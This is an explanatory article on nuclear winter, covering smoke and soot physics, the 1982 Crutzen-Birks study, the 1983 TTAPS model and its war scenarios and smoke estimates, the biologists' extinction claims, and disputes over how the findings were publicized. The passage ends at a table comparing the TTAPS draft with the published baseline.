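# Nuclear winter: the science, the 1983 publicity campaign and the dispute over its credibility

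## How smoke from a nuclear war could cool the Earth, and what was known by 1982

Nuclear winter is the severe cooling and darkness that smoke from burning cities and forests would bring to large parts of the Earth after a nuclear war. The name dates from a 1983 paper in *Science* by Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and the astronomer Carl Sagan, known by their initials as TTAPS. Nobody has seen a nuclear winter, so the evidence comes from calculations, a handful of cities that burned in the Second World War, and comparisons with forest fires and volcanoes. Climate models later in the 1980s found milder cooling than TTAPS had, and scientists still disagree about how much smoke a war would produce. The dispute is also about the team's conduct, because Sagan and his colleagues publicized their result two months before the paper came out, and critics said that a wish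 for disarmament had shaped the research.

### From detonation to harvest

Many physical steps lie between a nuclear explosion and a failed harvest. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) treats them as a causal pathway and warns that the uncertainty at each step carries into the next, so the end of the pathway is always less certain than the beginning.

In 1986 the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), an international scientific body, published a two-volume assessment with a full set of estimates for a war between the superpowers. Its *Executive Summary* assumes a war of about 6,000 megatons, roughly half of what the two alliances then owned. A megaton is the explosive energy of one million tons of TNT. The heat flash of each explosion sets fire to whatever will burn, and the blast starts more fires. Death and devastation could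 cover up to 500 square kilometers per megaton. The effect on the climate depends less on the total megatonnage than on how many of the explosions happen over cities and industrial centers, because a missile silo in open country has little around it to burn.

Some of these fires would be larger than any on record. The Hamburg firestorm of 1943 covered 12 square kilometers, whereas a single modern warhead could ignite a city of several hundred square kilometers at once, according to Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues (1986), in *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I*, the SCOPE volume on the atmosphere. How these fires develop depends on the fuel loading, the mass of burnable material per unit of ground area. Hamburg held about 470 kilograms per square meter before it burned, and some modern city centers come close to that over a few square kilometers. Where the fuel is dense, the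 ground flat and the wind light, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, in which air rushes inward from all sides and rises through a central column. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, point out that the inward wind keeps a firestorm from spreading but lets it consume everything inside, and that firestorms matter for the climate mainly because of how high they carry the smoke.

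The important part of the smoke is soot, or black carbon, which absorbs sunlight strongly. SCOPE estimated that soot makes up only about a tenth of the smoke from burning forests, a quarter to a third of the smoke from flaming wood and paper in cities, and half or more of the smoke from oil, plastics, rubber and asphalt. Smoke from a burning city would therefore absorb much more sunlight than smoke from a forest of the same mass. SCOPE assumed that 25 to 30 percent of the burnable material in the cities of the developed world would catch fire. After early losses to rain, this would leave 50 to 150 teragrams (million metric tonnes) of smoke in the air, of which about 30 teragrams would be soot.

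It is hard to estimate how much smoke would be lost early. A big fire draws up moist air, which cools as it rises and condenses into a thundercloud. Rain from that cloud can wash smoke back to the ground, a process called rainout. At Hiroshima, black rain began within 20 minutes of the blast, and parts of the city received 5 to 10 centimeters in one to three hours. Studies from the 1980s assumed that rain would remove 30 to 50 percent of the smoke on the first day, but SCOPE itself listed this assumption as a major uncertainty.

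The same moisture helps the smoke climb, since condensing water releases heat. Pittock and colleagues describe a simulation by the meteorologist William Cotton of a fire in Denver on a June morning, in weather that produced real thunderstorms later that day. With the most intense fire, the updraft passed 75 meters per second, smoke reached the top of the cloud in less than five minutes, and over half of it ended up above the tropopause, the boundary between the troposphere, where most weather occurs, and the stratosphere above. With a tenth of the heat, much more of the smoke stayed near the ground. In a similar simulation with perfectly dry air, most of the smoke stopped at 4 or 5 kilometers. Rain removed less than 2 percent of the smoke in Cotton's model, but the model left out the formation of droplets around smoke particles, one of the main ways water captures them, so this figure is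 weak evidence of how much smoke rain would remove.

After the fire lofts the soot, sunlight warms it, and the soot heats the surrounding air, which rises and carries the soot higher. Winds would spread the smoke around much of the Northern Hemisphere within a few weeks. SCOPE calculated that if 30 teragrams of soot covered the middle latitudes, the ground there would lose at least 90 percent of its sunlight. After a war between spring and early fall, land temperatures under dense patches of smoke could drop 20 to 40°C below normal within days. A winter war would cool the land much less, and in many places the result might resemble an unusually bad winter.

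Crops can fail well short of those extremes. At a 1985 symposium, the geographer Gilbert White said that a single day of freezing temperatures could wipe out all of Japan's rice, as John Ahearne recalled in Resources, the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future. Further south, drought is a greater danger than frost. According to SCOPE, large amounts of smoke in the atmosphere could all but eliminate the monsoon rains.

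### Why soot cools the ground

Optical depth, written τ, measures how much a layer of particles dims a beam of light. If the beam has intensity $I_0$ above the layer and travels straight down, its intensity below is

$$I = I_0\, e^{-\tau}.$$

With the sun overhead, smoke with an optical depth of 1 lets through 37 percent of direct sunlight. Each added unit cuts that light by a factor of about 2.7, so an optical depth of 3 lets through 5 percent. Optical depth is proportional to the mass of smoke overhead, so doubling the amount of the same smoke raises the optical depth from 3 to 6 and cuts direct sunlight to a quarter of one percent. When the sun is 60 degrees from the vertical, its light crosses twice as much smoke, and a layer with an optical depth of 1 lets through only 14 percent.

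The formula covers only the direct beam. A particle can take light out of the beam by absorbing it or by scattering it in another direction, and most scattered light still travels on toward the ground. Pittock and colleagues write that mineral dust absorbs the light in about 2 of every 100 encounters between light and a particle, while smoke that is one-fifth soot absorbs it in about half. Dust therefore turns the sky white and leaves the ground fairly bright, while smoke with the same optical depth makes it dark. Volcanic dust, like mineral dust, absorbs little light. Martin (1988), in *Nuclear winter*, a sociological study of the controversy, records that some critics cited past eruptions to argue that a nuclear war would do no worse, and that defenders of the theory replied by pointing to this difference between dust and smoke.

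The energy that soot absorbs stays in the atmosphere, so darkness alone does not explain the cold. Normally, clouds and the surface reflect about 30 percent of incoming sunlight, the air absorbs 25 percent, and the surface absorbs 45 percent, which it then passes to the air above. Thick smoke moves most of the absorption from the ground to the upper part of the smoke layer. Because smoke is darker than clouds, the planet may reflect only 10 to 15 percent of sunlight and absorb more solar energy than before, even as the ground under the smoke cools.

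Smoke cools the ground because it blocks sunlight much more than it blocks the infrared radiation through which the ground keeps losing heat. Infrared passes through smoke more easily because its wavelengths are long compared with the size of a smoke particle. Carbon dioxide has the opposite effect, since it lets sunlight in and hinders infrared on the way out.

The height of the smoke also affects the temperature at the surface. A thin layer of smoke near the surface can warm the ground. Smoke above most of the water vapor and carbon dioxide radiates its heat easily to space, and less of that heat comes back down. Ramaswamy and Kiehl (1985), whose results Pittock and colleagues report, compared two vertical distributions of the same quantity of smoke. Smoke spread evenly up to 10 kilometers cooled the surface by 32°C after 20 days, considerably more than when most of the smoke was at low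 altitude.

A little smoke barely cools the ground, because enough sunlight still reaches the surface to make warm air rise, which ties the surface temperature to that of the air above. At an absorption optical depth of roughly 1, the air stops rising and the surface temperature falls steeply. Modest differences in the assumed amount or height of the smoke can therefore lead to large differences in the predicted cooling, which is much of the reason the later arguments over soot and rainout were so fierce.

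How long the cold lasts depends on how high the smoke rises. In the troposphere, which reaches up to about 11 to 13 kilometers at middle latitudes, rain can clear smoke in days or weeks. The stratosphere above it has almost no rain, and its air mixes slowly because warmer layers lie on top of colder ones, so soot there could stay for a year or more. A smoke layer can also prevent the storms that would wash it out, because the sun heats its top while the air below stays cold.

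### The ozone worry and the 1975 study

A few studies of weapons effects in the 1960s had briefly mentioned smoke's effect on climate, but nobody had estimated its size. The global dangers that scientists studied in the 1970s were fallout and damage to the ozone layer, which shields the surface from ultraviolet light.

That concern grew out of a dispute over supersonic airliners. Around 1970, the Dutch atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen and the American chemist Harold Johnston each pointed out that nitrogen oxides in aircraft exhaust could destroy ozone in the stratosphere. Nuclear fireballs also produce nitrogen oxides, and according to Martin, the first studies of how bomb tests had affected ozone aimed to show that the aircraft would be harmless. A couple of years later, a few researchers asked what a full-scale nuclear war would do to ozone.

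The chemistry takes two reactions:

$$\mathrm{NO + O_3 \rightarrow NO_2 + O_2}$$

$$\mathrm{NO_2 + O \rightarrow NO + O_2}$$

Nitric oxide (NO) takes an oxygen atom from ozone and gives it to a free oxygen atom, which leaves the nitric oxide unchanged and able to repeat the process. A fireball makes about 5,000 tonnes of nitric oxide per megaton of explosive power. Pittock and colleagues estimated that only 400 to 900 megatons would double the natural amount of nitrogen oxides in the stratosphere.

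In April 1974 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency asked the National Academy of Sciences for a study, as the agency recounts in *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War*. The Academy's 1975 report, *Long-Term Worldwide Effects of Multiple Nuclear-Weapons Detonations*, estimated that a 10,000-megaton war might remove 30 to 70 percent of the ozone column. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment repeated that figure in *The Effects of Nuclear War*.

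Changes in the arsenals were already weakening this result, as both sides replaced bombs of many megatons with larger numbers of smaller, more accurate warheads. A smaller fireball does not rise as far, and in the models of the time, nitrogen oxides destroyed ozone above about 17 kilometers but slightly increased it below. Warheads of less than 0.4 or 0.5 megatons deposit most of their nitrogen oxides below that height. Two wars with the same total megatonnage could therefore have very different effects on ozone, depending on the size of the individual weapons.

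### Ambio, Crutzen and Birks

By the early 1980s fear of nuclear war was again a mass political concern. The Soviet Union was deploying a new mobile missile, the SS-20, against Western Europe, and NATO had decided in 1979 to station American Pershing II and cruise missiles there in response. Large protests followed in European capitals. In the United States the freeze campaign called on both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons, and in June 1982 a disarmament rally in New York drew hundreds of thousands of people. The movement's best-known book, *The Fate of the Earth* by the journalist Jonathan Schell, came out that year after running as articles in *The New Yorker*. Schell argued that a nuclear war could end human life, chiefly through the loss of ozone. By then, Martin notes, the basis for expecting massive ozone loss had largely disappeared.

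*Ambio*, an environmental journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, planned a special issue on the aftermath of a nuclear war, with an openly political purpose. *The Laureate as Public Intellectual* (Fahy, 2023) quotes the introduction, which says the hope was that a realistic assessment "may help to deter such a catastrophe". One of the advisers who planned the issue and chose its authors was Joseph Rotblat, a nuclear physicist and a founder of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists worked to reduce the nuclear danger.

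The invitation reached Crutzen in the fall of 1981, at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry in Mainz. He brought in John Birks, a chemist on sabbatical there who had studied the effect of bomb tests on ozone as Johnston's student. Fishman, Birks and colleagues (2023) describe the pair's work in *A Tribute to Paul Crutzen (1933–2021)*. They planned to update the 1975 ozone calculation. *Ambio* had given all its authors the same war scenario, in which 14,741 warheads had a total yield of 5,742 megatons, an average of just under 0.4 megatons each. Birks calculated how much nitric oxide the explosions would produce, and Crutzen entered the result into his model of the atmosphere. To their surprise, the ozone layer remained intact. The model lost about half the ozone of the Northern Hemisphere only when they added explosions of several megatons.

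If the nitrogen oxides stayed in the lower atmosphere, they might instead produce smog, as car exhaust does in Los Angeles. Smog also needs hydrocarbons, which fires would supply. Crutzen had spent the previous years measuring the gases from burning vegetation in Brazil, so he and Birks already had a way to estimate these emissions. They assumed that the war would burn a million square kilometers of forest. Because smog also needs sunlight, they used figures for smoke from the literature on forest fires to check how much light would get through. They found that smoke might block as much as 99 percent of it.

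Birks co-wrote this account, which appeared four decades after the event in a tribute to a friend. But Martin's 1988 version agrees with it, and the ozone result fits the story. An author who only wanted an argument for disarmament would have had little reason to publish a calculation that weakened the argument Schell had just made famous. The peace movement helps explain why *Ambio*'s editors asked the question, but not the result.

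In "The Atmosphere after a Nuclear War: Twilight at Noon," published in June 1982, Crutzen and Birks projected 200 to 400 teragrams of smoke particles over half of the Northern Hemisphere. According to the National Academies' summary, that was enough to cut noon sunlight in summer by a factor of 2 to 150. The wide range shows how rough the estimate was. It was also based mainly on forest fires, which produce the palest smoke, and left the much sootier smoke of burning cities to other researchers. Crutzen and Birks expected darkness and smog to cause famine among the survivors, but, as Scouras and colleagues note, they did not calculate the effect on temperature. They closed by hoping that others would analyze the problem more thoroughly.

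## The 1983 study: model, war scenarios and results

The TTAPS team estimated the effect on temperature within about a year, largely because its members already had the tools. All five had studied subjects such as asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions and Martian dust storms, according to the magazine Physics Today.

The method grew out of observations of Mars. In *Nuclear Winter*, an article for the Sunday newspaper supplement *Parade*, Sagan (1983) described how Mariner 9, the first spacecraft to orbit another planet, reached Mars in late 1971 during a global dust storm. As the dust settled over the following months, Sagan and his colleagues tracked air and ground temperatures. While dust filled the sky, the upper air was warmer than usual and the ground much colder. They could calculate how cold the ground should have been from the amount of dust.

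Sagan, who taught astronomy at Cornell University, then turned to the Earth with James Pollack and Brian Toon of NASA's Ames Research Center in California. They calculated how much a large volcanic eruption should cool the planet, generally a fraction of a degree, and their results agreed well with measurements. Richard Turco, who worked at the California firm R&D Associates, had studied the effects of nuclear weapons for many years. He and Thomas Ackerman joined the group to reassess the National Academy's 1975 study. At first they considered dust from explosions at ground level, and they added smoke when they heard about Crutzen and Birks's work. Sagan credited Turco with the name "nuclear winter."

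Mars and the volcanoes were good tests of the method's calculation of how a known layer of particles affects temperature. But Mars has no oceans or rain, and volcanic particles absorb little light. Neither case could show how fast rain would remove soot from the air, or how much heat the sea would supply to a darkened continent.

### Three linked models

According to NASA's summary of the TTAPS paper, the calculation had three stages: a war scenario, a model of the particles, and a model of radiation and convection.

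The scenario fixed how many weapons exploded, how large they were, and how many went off at ground level. Ground bursts, which an attacker would use against hardened missile silos, throw up fine dust, while airbursts over cities start fires. The team assumed that everything flammable would ignite wherever the heat flash delivered at least 20 calories per square centimeter, and that nothing would ignite outside that area. Muench, Banta and colleagues (1988), in *An Assessment of Global Atmospheric Effects of a Major Nuclear Conflict*, a review for the US Air Force, compare this dose to 20 minutes of midday sunshine delivered in one second. The rule ignores fires that spread outward and any shielding by hills, haze or other buildings. Scouras and colleagues count TTAPS among the studies that describe their war scenarios in detail, whereas some others start from an assumed mass of smoke without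 mentioning weapons.

The second model tracked the dust and smoke particles by size and height. Particles collide and stick together, the larger ones sink, and rain washes out the rest. The team assumed that rain would remove particles at the same rates as in the normal atmosphere. Muench and colleagues put these rates at about 60 percent of the soot per day in the lowest kilometer and 8 percent per day at a height of 10 kilometers. At these rates, only 6 percent of the soot in the lowest kilometer is left after three days, while half of the soot at 10 kilometers is still there after eight.

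This stage also left out the first hours and days after an attack, when the smoke would rise in thousands of separate plumes, many with their own thunderclouds. No computer of the time could simulate that, so the team started from a point when the smoke had already merged into an even layer. All the early studies did the same. Muench and colleagues call this a potentially serious gap, because rain could first remove soot while it was still in the plumes.

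The third model calculated the temperature from the particles. It was one-dimensional, treating the atmosphere as a single column of stacked layers in which conditions changed only with height. For each layer, it added up the sunlight absorbed and the infrared gained and lost. Where the air below became too warm for the air above, the model moved heat upward, as rising air would. TTAPS ran the column separately over land and over ocean. The column had no winds, so mild sea air never reached the land and smoke never drifted from where it started. It also had no seasons, because it used the average sunlight for the whole year.

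### The wars and their results

The team simulated several dozen wars with these models. They labeled a case "nominal" if it used the values they thought most probable for uncertain quantities, and "severe" if it used worse values that they still found plausible. The table shows four of the main cases. The descriptions of the wars come from Sagan's *Foreign Affairs* essay *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*. A counterforce attack is on military targets, and a countervalue attack is on cities and industry.

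| Case | Yield and number of explosions | Share of yield on cities and industry | Daylight, average for the Northern Hemisphere | Lowest temperature on land | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, both kinds of target | 5,000 megatons, 10,400 explosions | 20% | A few percent of normal | About −23°C | Below freezing for several months |
| Counterforce only | 3,000 megatons, 2,250 explosions | None | Dimmed by dust alone | 5 to 10°C below normal | Still cooler than normal after 300 days |
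| City centers only | 100 megatons, 1,000 explosions | 100% | A few percent of normal | About −23°C | Below freezing for about two months |
| "Severe," both kinds of target | 10,000 megatons, 16,160 explosions | 15% | About 0.1% of normal | Colder than the baseline | Daylight takes a year or more to recover |

Many plants can barely make as much food as they use up at a few percent of normal daylight, and photosynthesis stops at 0.1 percent. These light levels are averages over half the planet. Sagan wrote that in the latitudes under attack, it might be too dark to see at midday for more than a week.

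Published accounts give different figures for the lowest temperature in the baseline war. In the paper, it is about 250 kelvin (−23°C), three weeks after the war. Sagan gave it as −25°C in *Parade*. The range of −15 to −25°C in the paper's abstract covers many different exchanges of several thousand megatons and is not a margin of error around the baseline. All these figures are averages for land away from the coasts and exclude warming from the sea.

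Another difficulty is that the model had no seasons. It started from a yearly average, so the team had to infer what would happen in July. Sagan told *Parade*'s readers that the land would stay below freezing for months "even for a summer war." Muench and colleagues note that the early investigators expected the largest temperature drops in the middle of continents in summer and smaller ones in winter, but a drop in July also starts from a higher temperature.

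The counterforce case is the mildest of the four because the team assumed that nothing would burn, including the grass around the silos. Its cooling came from fine dust in the stratosphere. Muench and colleagues compared the amount of dust in the TTAPS wars to that from the largest eruptions of the past 200 years, which seem to have cooled the surface by 1 or 2°C, and judged that dust alone would be "noticeable, but not disastrous." TTAPS calculated a cooling of 5 to 10°C. At least part of the gap arises because the volcanic figure includes the oceans, which hardly cool, while the TTAPS figure describes land that the model had cut off from them. For a "severe" version, with 5,000 megatons on military targets, the team assumed six times as much fine dust per megaton.

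Temperatures fell about as far in the 100-megaton war as in the baseline, but they recovered sooner because the war raised no dust into the stratosphere, where particles stay longest.

TTAPS also calculated heavier fallout than earlier studies had. Those studies counted the plumes that come down near each target within hours and the particles that reach the stratosphere, which take about a year to fall and lose most of their radioactivity by then. They largely neglected debris at heights in between, which comes down within days or weeks. Smaller warheads leave more of their debris at those heights. According to Sagan's *Parade* article, about 30 percent of the land at northern middle latitudes could receive a radiation dose of more than 250 rads in the baseline war. A dose of 400 rads kills more than half of the people exposed to it.

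An obvious objection is that the two superpowers exploded hundreds of megatons in the atmosphere before the 1963 test ban, and nobody noticed any cooling. Sagan replied that the tests were spread over many years and took place above desert, tundra and coral atolls, where they set no fires.

### How much smoke the cities would make

The temperatures depend on the mass of smoke, which is the area burned times the fuel burned per unit area times the fraction of that fuel that becomes smoke. Sagan gave these numbers for the baseline war in the notes to a table in *Foreign Affairs*. One square kilometer is $10^{10}$ square centimeters, and one teragram is $10^{12}$ grams.

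In the inner cities, 12,000 square kilometers burn, with 10 grams of fuel consumed on each square centimeter, and 1.1 percent of this turns into smoke:

$$1.2\times10^{14}\ \text{cm}^2 \times 10\ \text{g/cm}^2 \times 0.011 \approx 1.3\times10^{13}\ \text{g} = 13\ \text{teragrams}.$$

In the suburbs, 230,000 square kilometers burn, with 1.5 grams consumed on each square centimeter and 3.6 percent turning into smoke:

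$$2.3\times10^{15}\ \text{cm}^2 \times 1.5\ \text{g/cm}^2 \times 0.036 \approx 1.24\times10^{14}\ \text{g} = 124\ \text{teragrams}.$$

In the baseline war, fires in cities and suburbs produce about 137 teragrams of smoke, and forest fires add more. Nine-tenths of the urban smoke comes from the suburbs, so burning half as much fuel in the inner cities would lower the urban total only to about 131 teragrams.

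If 1.8 percent of the suburban fuel became smoke instead of 3.6 percent, the total would fall to 75 teragrams. Halving the suburban area, or the fuel on it, would have the same effect, and halving any two of the three would leave only 44 teragrams. Sagan put the threshold for severe effects on the climate at about 100 teragrams of smoke released at once, and went on to use that threshold in an argument for arms cuts. None of the three inputs was known to within a factor of two, so an error in any one of them could move the urban smoke from well above the threshold to below it.

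The effect on sunlight can be estimated with the formula for optical depth. Muench and colleagues report that TTAPS took each gram of smoke to absorb as much light as a black sheet of 2 square meters. Pure soot would absorb about five times as much, but the team assumed that real smoke contains oils and other material that dilute the soot. If the smoke spreads evenly over half the Northern Hemisphere, about 130 million square kilometers, 137 teragrams gives

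$$\tau = \frac{2\ \text{m}^2/\text{g} \times 1.37\times10^{14}\ \text{g}}{1.3\times10^{14}\ \text{m}^2} \approx 2.1.$$

With the sun overhead, absorption alone would then leave 12 percent of the direct light. With 75 teragrams, the optical depth is about 1.2, and 31 percent of the direct light remains. This rough calculation omits scattering, forest smoke and the longer path of slanting light, all of which would darken the ground further. But it shows that halving one number brings the city smoke almost down to an absorption optical depth of 1, where the steep fall in surface temperature begins.

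The figure of 10 grams per square centimeter for inner cities equals 100 kilograms per square meter, about a fifth of what Hamburg held before it burned. Averaged over cities and suburbs, Sagan's numbers give 1.9 grams burned per square centimeter, as Muench and colleagues also report. They put soot at a fifth of the smoke, which makes about 27 teragrams of soot from the cities and suburbs, close to the 30 teragrams that SCOPE settled on three years later. When Muench's group visited four research centers in March 1984, the scientists there thought that TTAPS and the other early researchers had chosen middle values where the data were poor, and that one could argue for higher or lower ones. Critics later judged those choices more harshly.

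### The 100-megaton war

The team was most surprised to find that a small war could be nearly as bad for the climate as a large one. In the city-center case, 100 megatons (less than 1 percent of the world's arsenals) produced darkness and cold almost as severe as 5,000 megatons did. In the abstract, the team presented this as a sign that the threshold for such effects might be very low.

The 100-megaton case assumed 1,000 bombs of 100 kilotons each, each about eight times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Sagan described the result as the burning centers of 100 major cities in NATO and the Warsaw Pact, which comes to about ten bombs per city. Martin found that people often took the case to mean 100 bombs on 100 cities. He adds that a 100-megaton attack with realistic military aims would set few cities on fire and would probably cause little cooling.

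The 100-megaton war is also closer in scale to the 5,000-megaton baseline than the total yields suggest. Only 20 percent of the baseline yield falls on cities and industry, so the 100 megatons should be compared with 1,000. Most of the remaining baseline yield raises dust.

The 100-megaton war also produces three to five times as much smoke per square kilometer of inner city as the larger baseline war. The baseline figure is about 1,100 tonnes. For the 100-megaton war, Sagan's notes give 3,300 tonnes, based on 10 grams of fuel burned per square centimeter and 3.3 percent of it becoming smoke. The *Science* paper used 20 grams and 2.6 percent, which gives 5,200 tonnes.

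The 100-megaton result depends heavily on how much smoke each square kilometer of burned city is assumed to produce. With Sagan's figure of 3,300 tonnes, each of the 1,000 bombs has to burn about 30 square kilometers for the total to reach 100 teragrams. With the baseline's 1,100 tonnes, each has to burn about 90. SCOPE's upper figure for the area of death and devastation, 500 square kilometers per megaton, gives a 100-kilotonne bomb only 50. The result therefore holds for 1,000 well-placed fires in very smoky cities, but it is weak evidence that any 100-megaton war would cause a nuclear winter.

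### The caveats in print

Turco and his colleagues described their results in the abstract as "necessarily imprecise," but added that the most probable effects were serious. Sagan wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the calculations could not be "assured prognostications" of a war's effects, and that an accurate three-dimensional calculation would help.

Their most important caveat concerned the oceans. Water holds so much heat that the air over the sea would cool by no more than about 3°C, and winds would carry some of that warmth inland. They estimated in the body of the paper that the real temperature drop might be about 30 percent smaller than the model's in continental interiors and about 70 percent smaller along the coasts. For the baseline war, the inland correction would raise the minimum from −23°C, the figure most people heard, to about −13°C, which is still a hard freeze.

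Sagan mentioned the 30 percent in *Foreign Affairs* and then set it aside for the rest of the essay, "to provide a small margin of safety." In *Parade* he wrote that narrow strips of coast would escape the cold and that moving air would thin the smoke over the north, but he gave the full −25°C for the interior. Martin complains that most readers and commentators relied on the abstract and tables, which featured the uncorrected land temperatures, and so missed the qualification in the text.

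Sagan also listed omissions that made the results too mild. In the baseline case, rain removed smoke throughout the troposphere, although the upper part can be very dry. The baseline also left out the slowing of vertical mixing once soot had warmed the air above a cold surface, which would keep the smoke up longer. Michael MacCracken of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory included slower removal by rain in his own calculation that year. His minimum temperatures were a little lower than those of TTAPS, but the cold took twice as long to reach its worst and twice as long to ease. A calmer, drier atmosphere would therefore prolong the cold, although the oceans, whose effect was also neglected, would make it less severe.

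Several researchers, including MacCracken and Vladimir Aleksandrov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, got results that seemed to confirm TTAPS. Sagan counted half a dozen such calculations. Muench and colleagues concluded that the results agreed so well because the groups had all used the same or similar figures for soot, skipped the early plumes, and ended up with optical depths above 3 for up to two weeks. The meteorologist Richard Lindzen pointed out at a seminar that beyond this level the amount of smoke hardly matters, because almost no sunlight is left to block. The agreement was therefore good evidence that so much smoke would chill the land, but it did not test whether a war would produce that much.

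### The biologists' companion paper

The same issue of *Science* carried a second paper, *Long-Term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War*, by the ecologist Paul Ehrlich and 19 others, including Sagan. It grew out of an April 1983 meeting at which 40 biologists assessed the TTAPS results. The paper went beyond the effects on light and temperature that TTAPS had studied to consider what would survive a war.

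The biologists took the 10,000-megaton "severe" case as their reference instead of the baseline. The TTAPS team had used the same yield as its baseline in an early draft. According to Martin, the biologists reasoned that decision-makers ought to know the consequences of the wars most likely to cause long-term harm. This is a defensible reason for studying a worst case, but the biological conclusions therefore apply to a war with twice the yield of the baseline and more pessimistic values for the uncertain quantities.

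Sagan set out the biological argument at length in *Foreign Affairs*, starting with farming. Cooling of 12 to 15°C would end wheat and corn production in the United States even if every tractor and fertilizer plant survived. Cities hold about a week's food, and without transport they could not get the grain in storage. Countries far from the war would also starve, because many depend on imported food. Japan, for example, imported 75 percent of its food.

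Survivors would then turn to wild plants and animals, just as these were dying. Two-thirds of all species live within 25 degrees of the equator, where temperatures barely change over the year, so tropical species have little tolerance for cold. In the sea, darkness would kill the microscopic algae that feed everything above them. When the smoke cleared, a damaged ozone layer would let in more ultraviolet light. (Martin objects here that smaller warheads had made this threat much less serious.)

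The authors worried most about the combined effects of these stresses, which they called synergisms. Radiation and ultraviolet light would weaken immune systems. Birds are more sensitive to radiation than insects are, so disease-carrying insects might multiply as the birds that eat them died, at a time when medical care no longer existed. No experiment had exposed even an aquarium to cold, darkness, poisonous smoke and radiation at once. Sagan saw this ignorance as a reason for more alarm because, in his view, overlooked effects of nuclear weapons had nearly always made things worse. The history of fallout and ozone gives his argument some force, but no one can estimate how many people an unknown interaction would kill.

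The biologists went further than TTAPS had. They said that there might eventually be no human survivors in the Northern Hemisphere, and that almost any realistic exchange between the superpowers was likely to cause extinctions on the scale of those that ended the age of the dinosaurs. In that event, they wrote, "the possibility of the extinction of Homo sapiens cannot be excluded."

This sentence is hard to refute because it gives no probability of extinction. But it can be true only if severe cold and darkness reach the Southern Hemisphere, because people there would otherwise survive. The TTAPS model could not calculate whether smoke would cross the equator, because it represented the atmosphere as a single column of air. The team inferred that it would from how sunlight would heat the smoke and set the air in motion, and from Martian storms, in which dust spreads from one hemisphere to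 the other. Sagan himself expected the Southern Hemisphere to be less cold and less dark than the Northern. By Martin's account, Ehrlich and his co-authors applied the TTAPS land temperatures to the whole globe.

Martin also found that the paper mentions human extinction only in its summary and conclusion, and never explains how the last people would die. His counterexample is Tasmania, a far-southern island with a mild maritime climate, plenty of hydroelectric power, and enough sheep to feed a modest population through a failed harvest. The paper also leaves out the possibility that people in rich countries could make their food reserves last much longer by eating grain instead of feeding it to animals, and that poor countries could plant food on land then used for export crops. These measures would not prevent an enormous famine after the 10,000-megaton war, but they would make it much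 less likely to kill everyone.

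## From closed review to public launch, April to December 1983

Both papers appeared in *Science* on December 23, 1983, nine months after specialists began reading drafts of the TTAPS study and eight weeks after the public learned its main results. Critics later accused the team of advertising its findings before peer review. The team did advertise them before publication, but dozens of scientists had already reviewed the work privately, and *Science* had apparently accepted the paper.

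### The closed meeting in Cambridge

The team was circulating a long report on its calculations by March 1983 (National Security Archive, *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War*, 2024, on the website Portside). MacCracken (1985) recalls in *Global Atmospheric Effects of Nuclear War* that many atmospheric scientists saw early versions that spring. Groups in Colorado, Moscow and Los Alamos, and his own group at Livermore, set out to improve on the calculations with more realistic climate models.

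From April 22 to 26, almost 100 scientists met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to examine the findings. The organizers said they kept the press out to avoid sensationalism and premature disclosure. They taped the sessions, but Sagan repeatedly refused to release the transcript, according to *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, a 1986 *Wall Street Journal* article by Russell Seitz, a visiting scholar at Harvard's Center for International Affairs. Seitz wrote that most of the participants he interviewed did not describe the theory's reception as cordial or consensual, and that Sagan sent the participants a questionnaire and picked his two dozen favorite quotations from the replies. Seitz was a fierce critic of the theory and did not say how many people he had interviewed, but without a transcript nobody outside the meeting could correct him.

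The transcript would have helped settle a dispute over what a Soviet scientist said at the meeting. Seitz, citing the MIT physicist Kosta Tsipis, reported that the scientist had called the team fools for applying such models to a disturbed atmosphere. The TTAPS team replied that the only Soviet scientist there was Vladimir Aleksandrov, that the transcript contained no such remark, and that Tsipis denied the story. Martin later printed a memo in which Tsipis gave a third version: a Russian scientist had stood up and objected, referring to the one-dimensional model, that one cannot use climate models as if the war itself would not disturb the atmosphere. Tsipis and Sagan then agreed by telephone that Sagan would report only that Tsipis denied discussing three-dimensional models, and the published letter simplified this further.

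The insult is unproven, but someone probably did raise the objection, and it was a good one. Scientists at Livermore conceded in August that their calculations assumed the winds and rain of a normal atmosphere, which was "clearly not valid," and that nobody yet had the tools to do better. But they suspected that a realistic treatment would show the darkness lasting longer, because there would be less rain to clear the smoke.

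### How the draft changed

MacCracken told Martin in a 1988 letter that the draft paper had used a 10,000-megaton war as its baseline. After receiving comments, the team corrected a factor-of-two error in the smoke density and cut the baseline to 5,000 megatons. The two changes offset each other, so the consequences of the baseline war stayed the same.

The error was probably in the density of the smoke particles themselves. The Livermore group, which MacCracken helped to lead, noted in August that the draft assumed 2 grams per cubic centimeter and that the right value was only 1. For a round particle of radius $r$ and density $\rho$, the shadow it casts per gram is

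$$\frac{\pi r^2}{\tfrac{4}{3}\pi r^3 \rho} = \frac{3}{4 r \rho}.$$

Halving the density of the smoke particles doubles the area they shade, because the same mass of smoke makes twice as many particles of the same size. Half as much smoke would then block as much light as before.

The Livermore report also preserves the draft's numbers, so readers can compare them with the ones Sagan later gave for the published baseline.

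| | TTAPS draft, as Livermore described it | Livermore's own case, August 1983 | TTAPS baseline, as Sagan described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total yield | 10,000 megatons | 5,300 megatons | 5,000 megatons |
| Share of yield on cities | Half | Not given | 20% |
| Urban area burned | 680,000 km² | Not given | 242,000 km² |
| Smoke from urban fires | About 350 teragrams | 150 teragrams | About 137 teragrams |

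MacCracken's summary seems too simple, given the figures in the table. The yield on cities fell by a factor of five, from 5,000 megatons to 1,000, but the smoke from urban fires fell by a factor of only about two and a half. Each megaton that hit a city therefore produced about twice as much smoke in the published baseline as in the draft. This may be partly because five times the yield on the same cities would burn much of the same ground twice.

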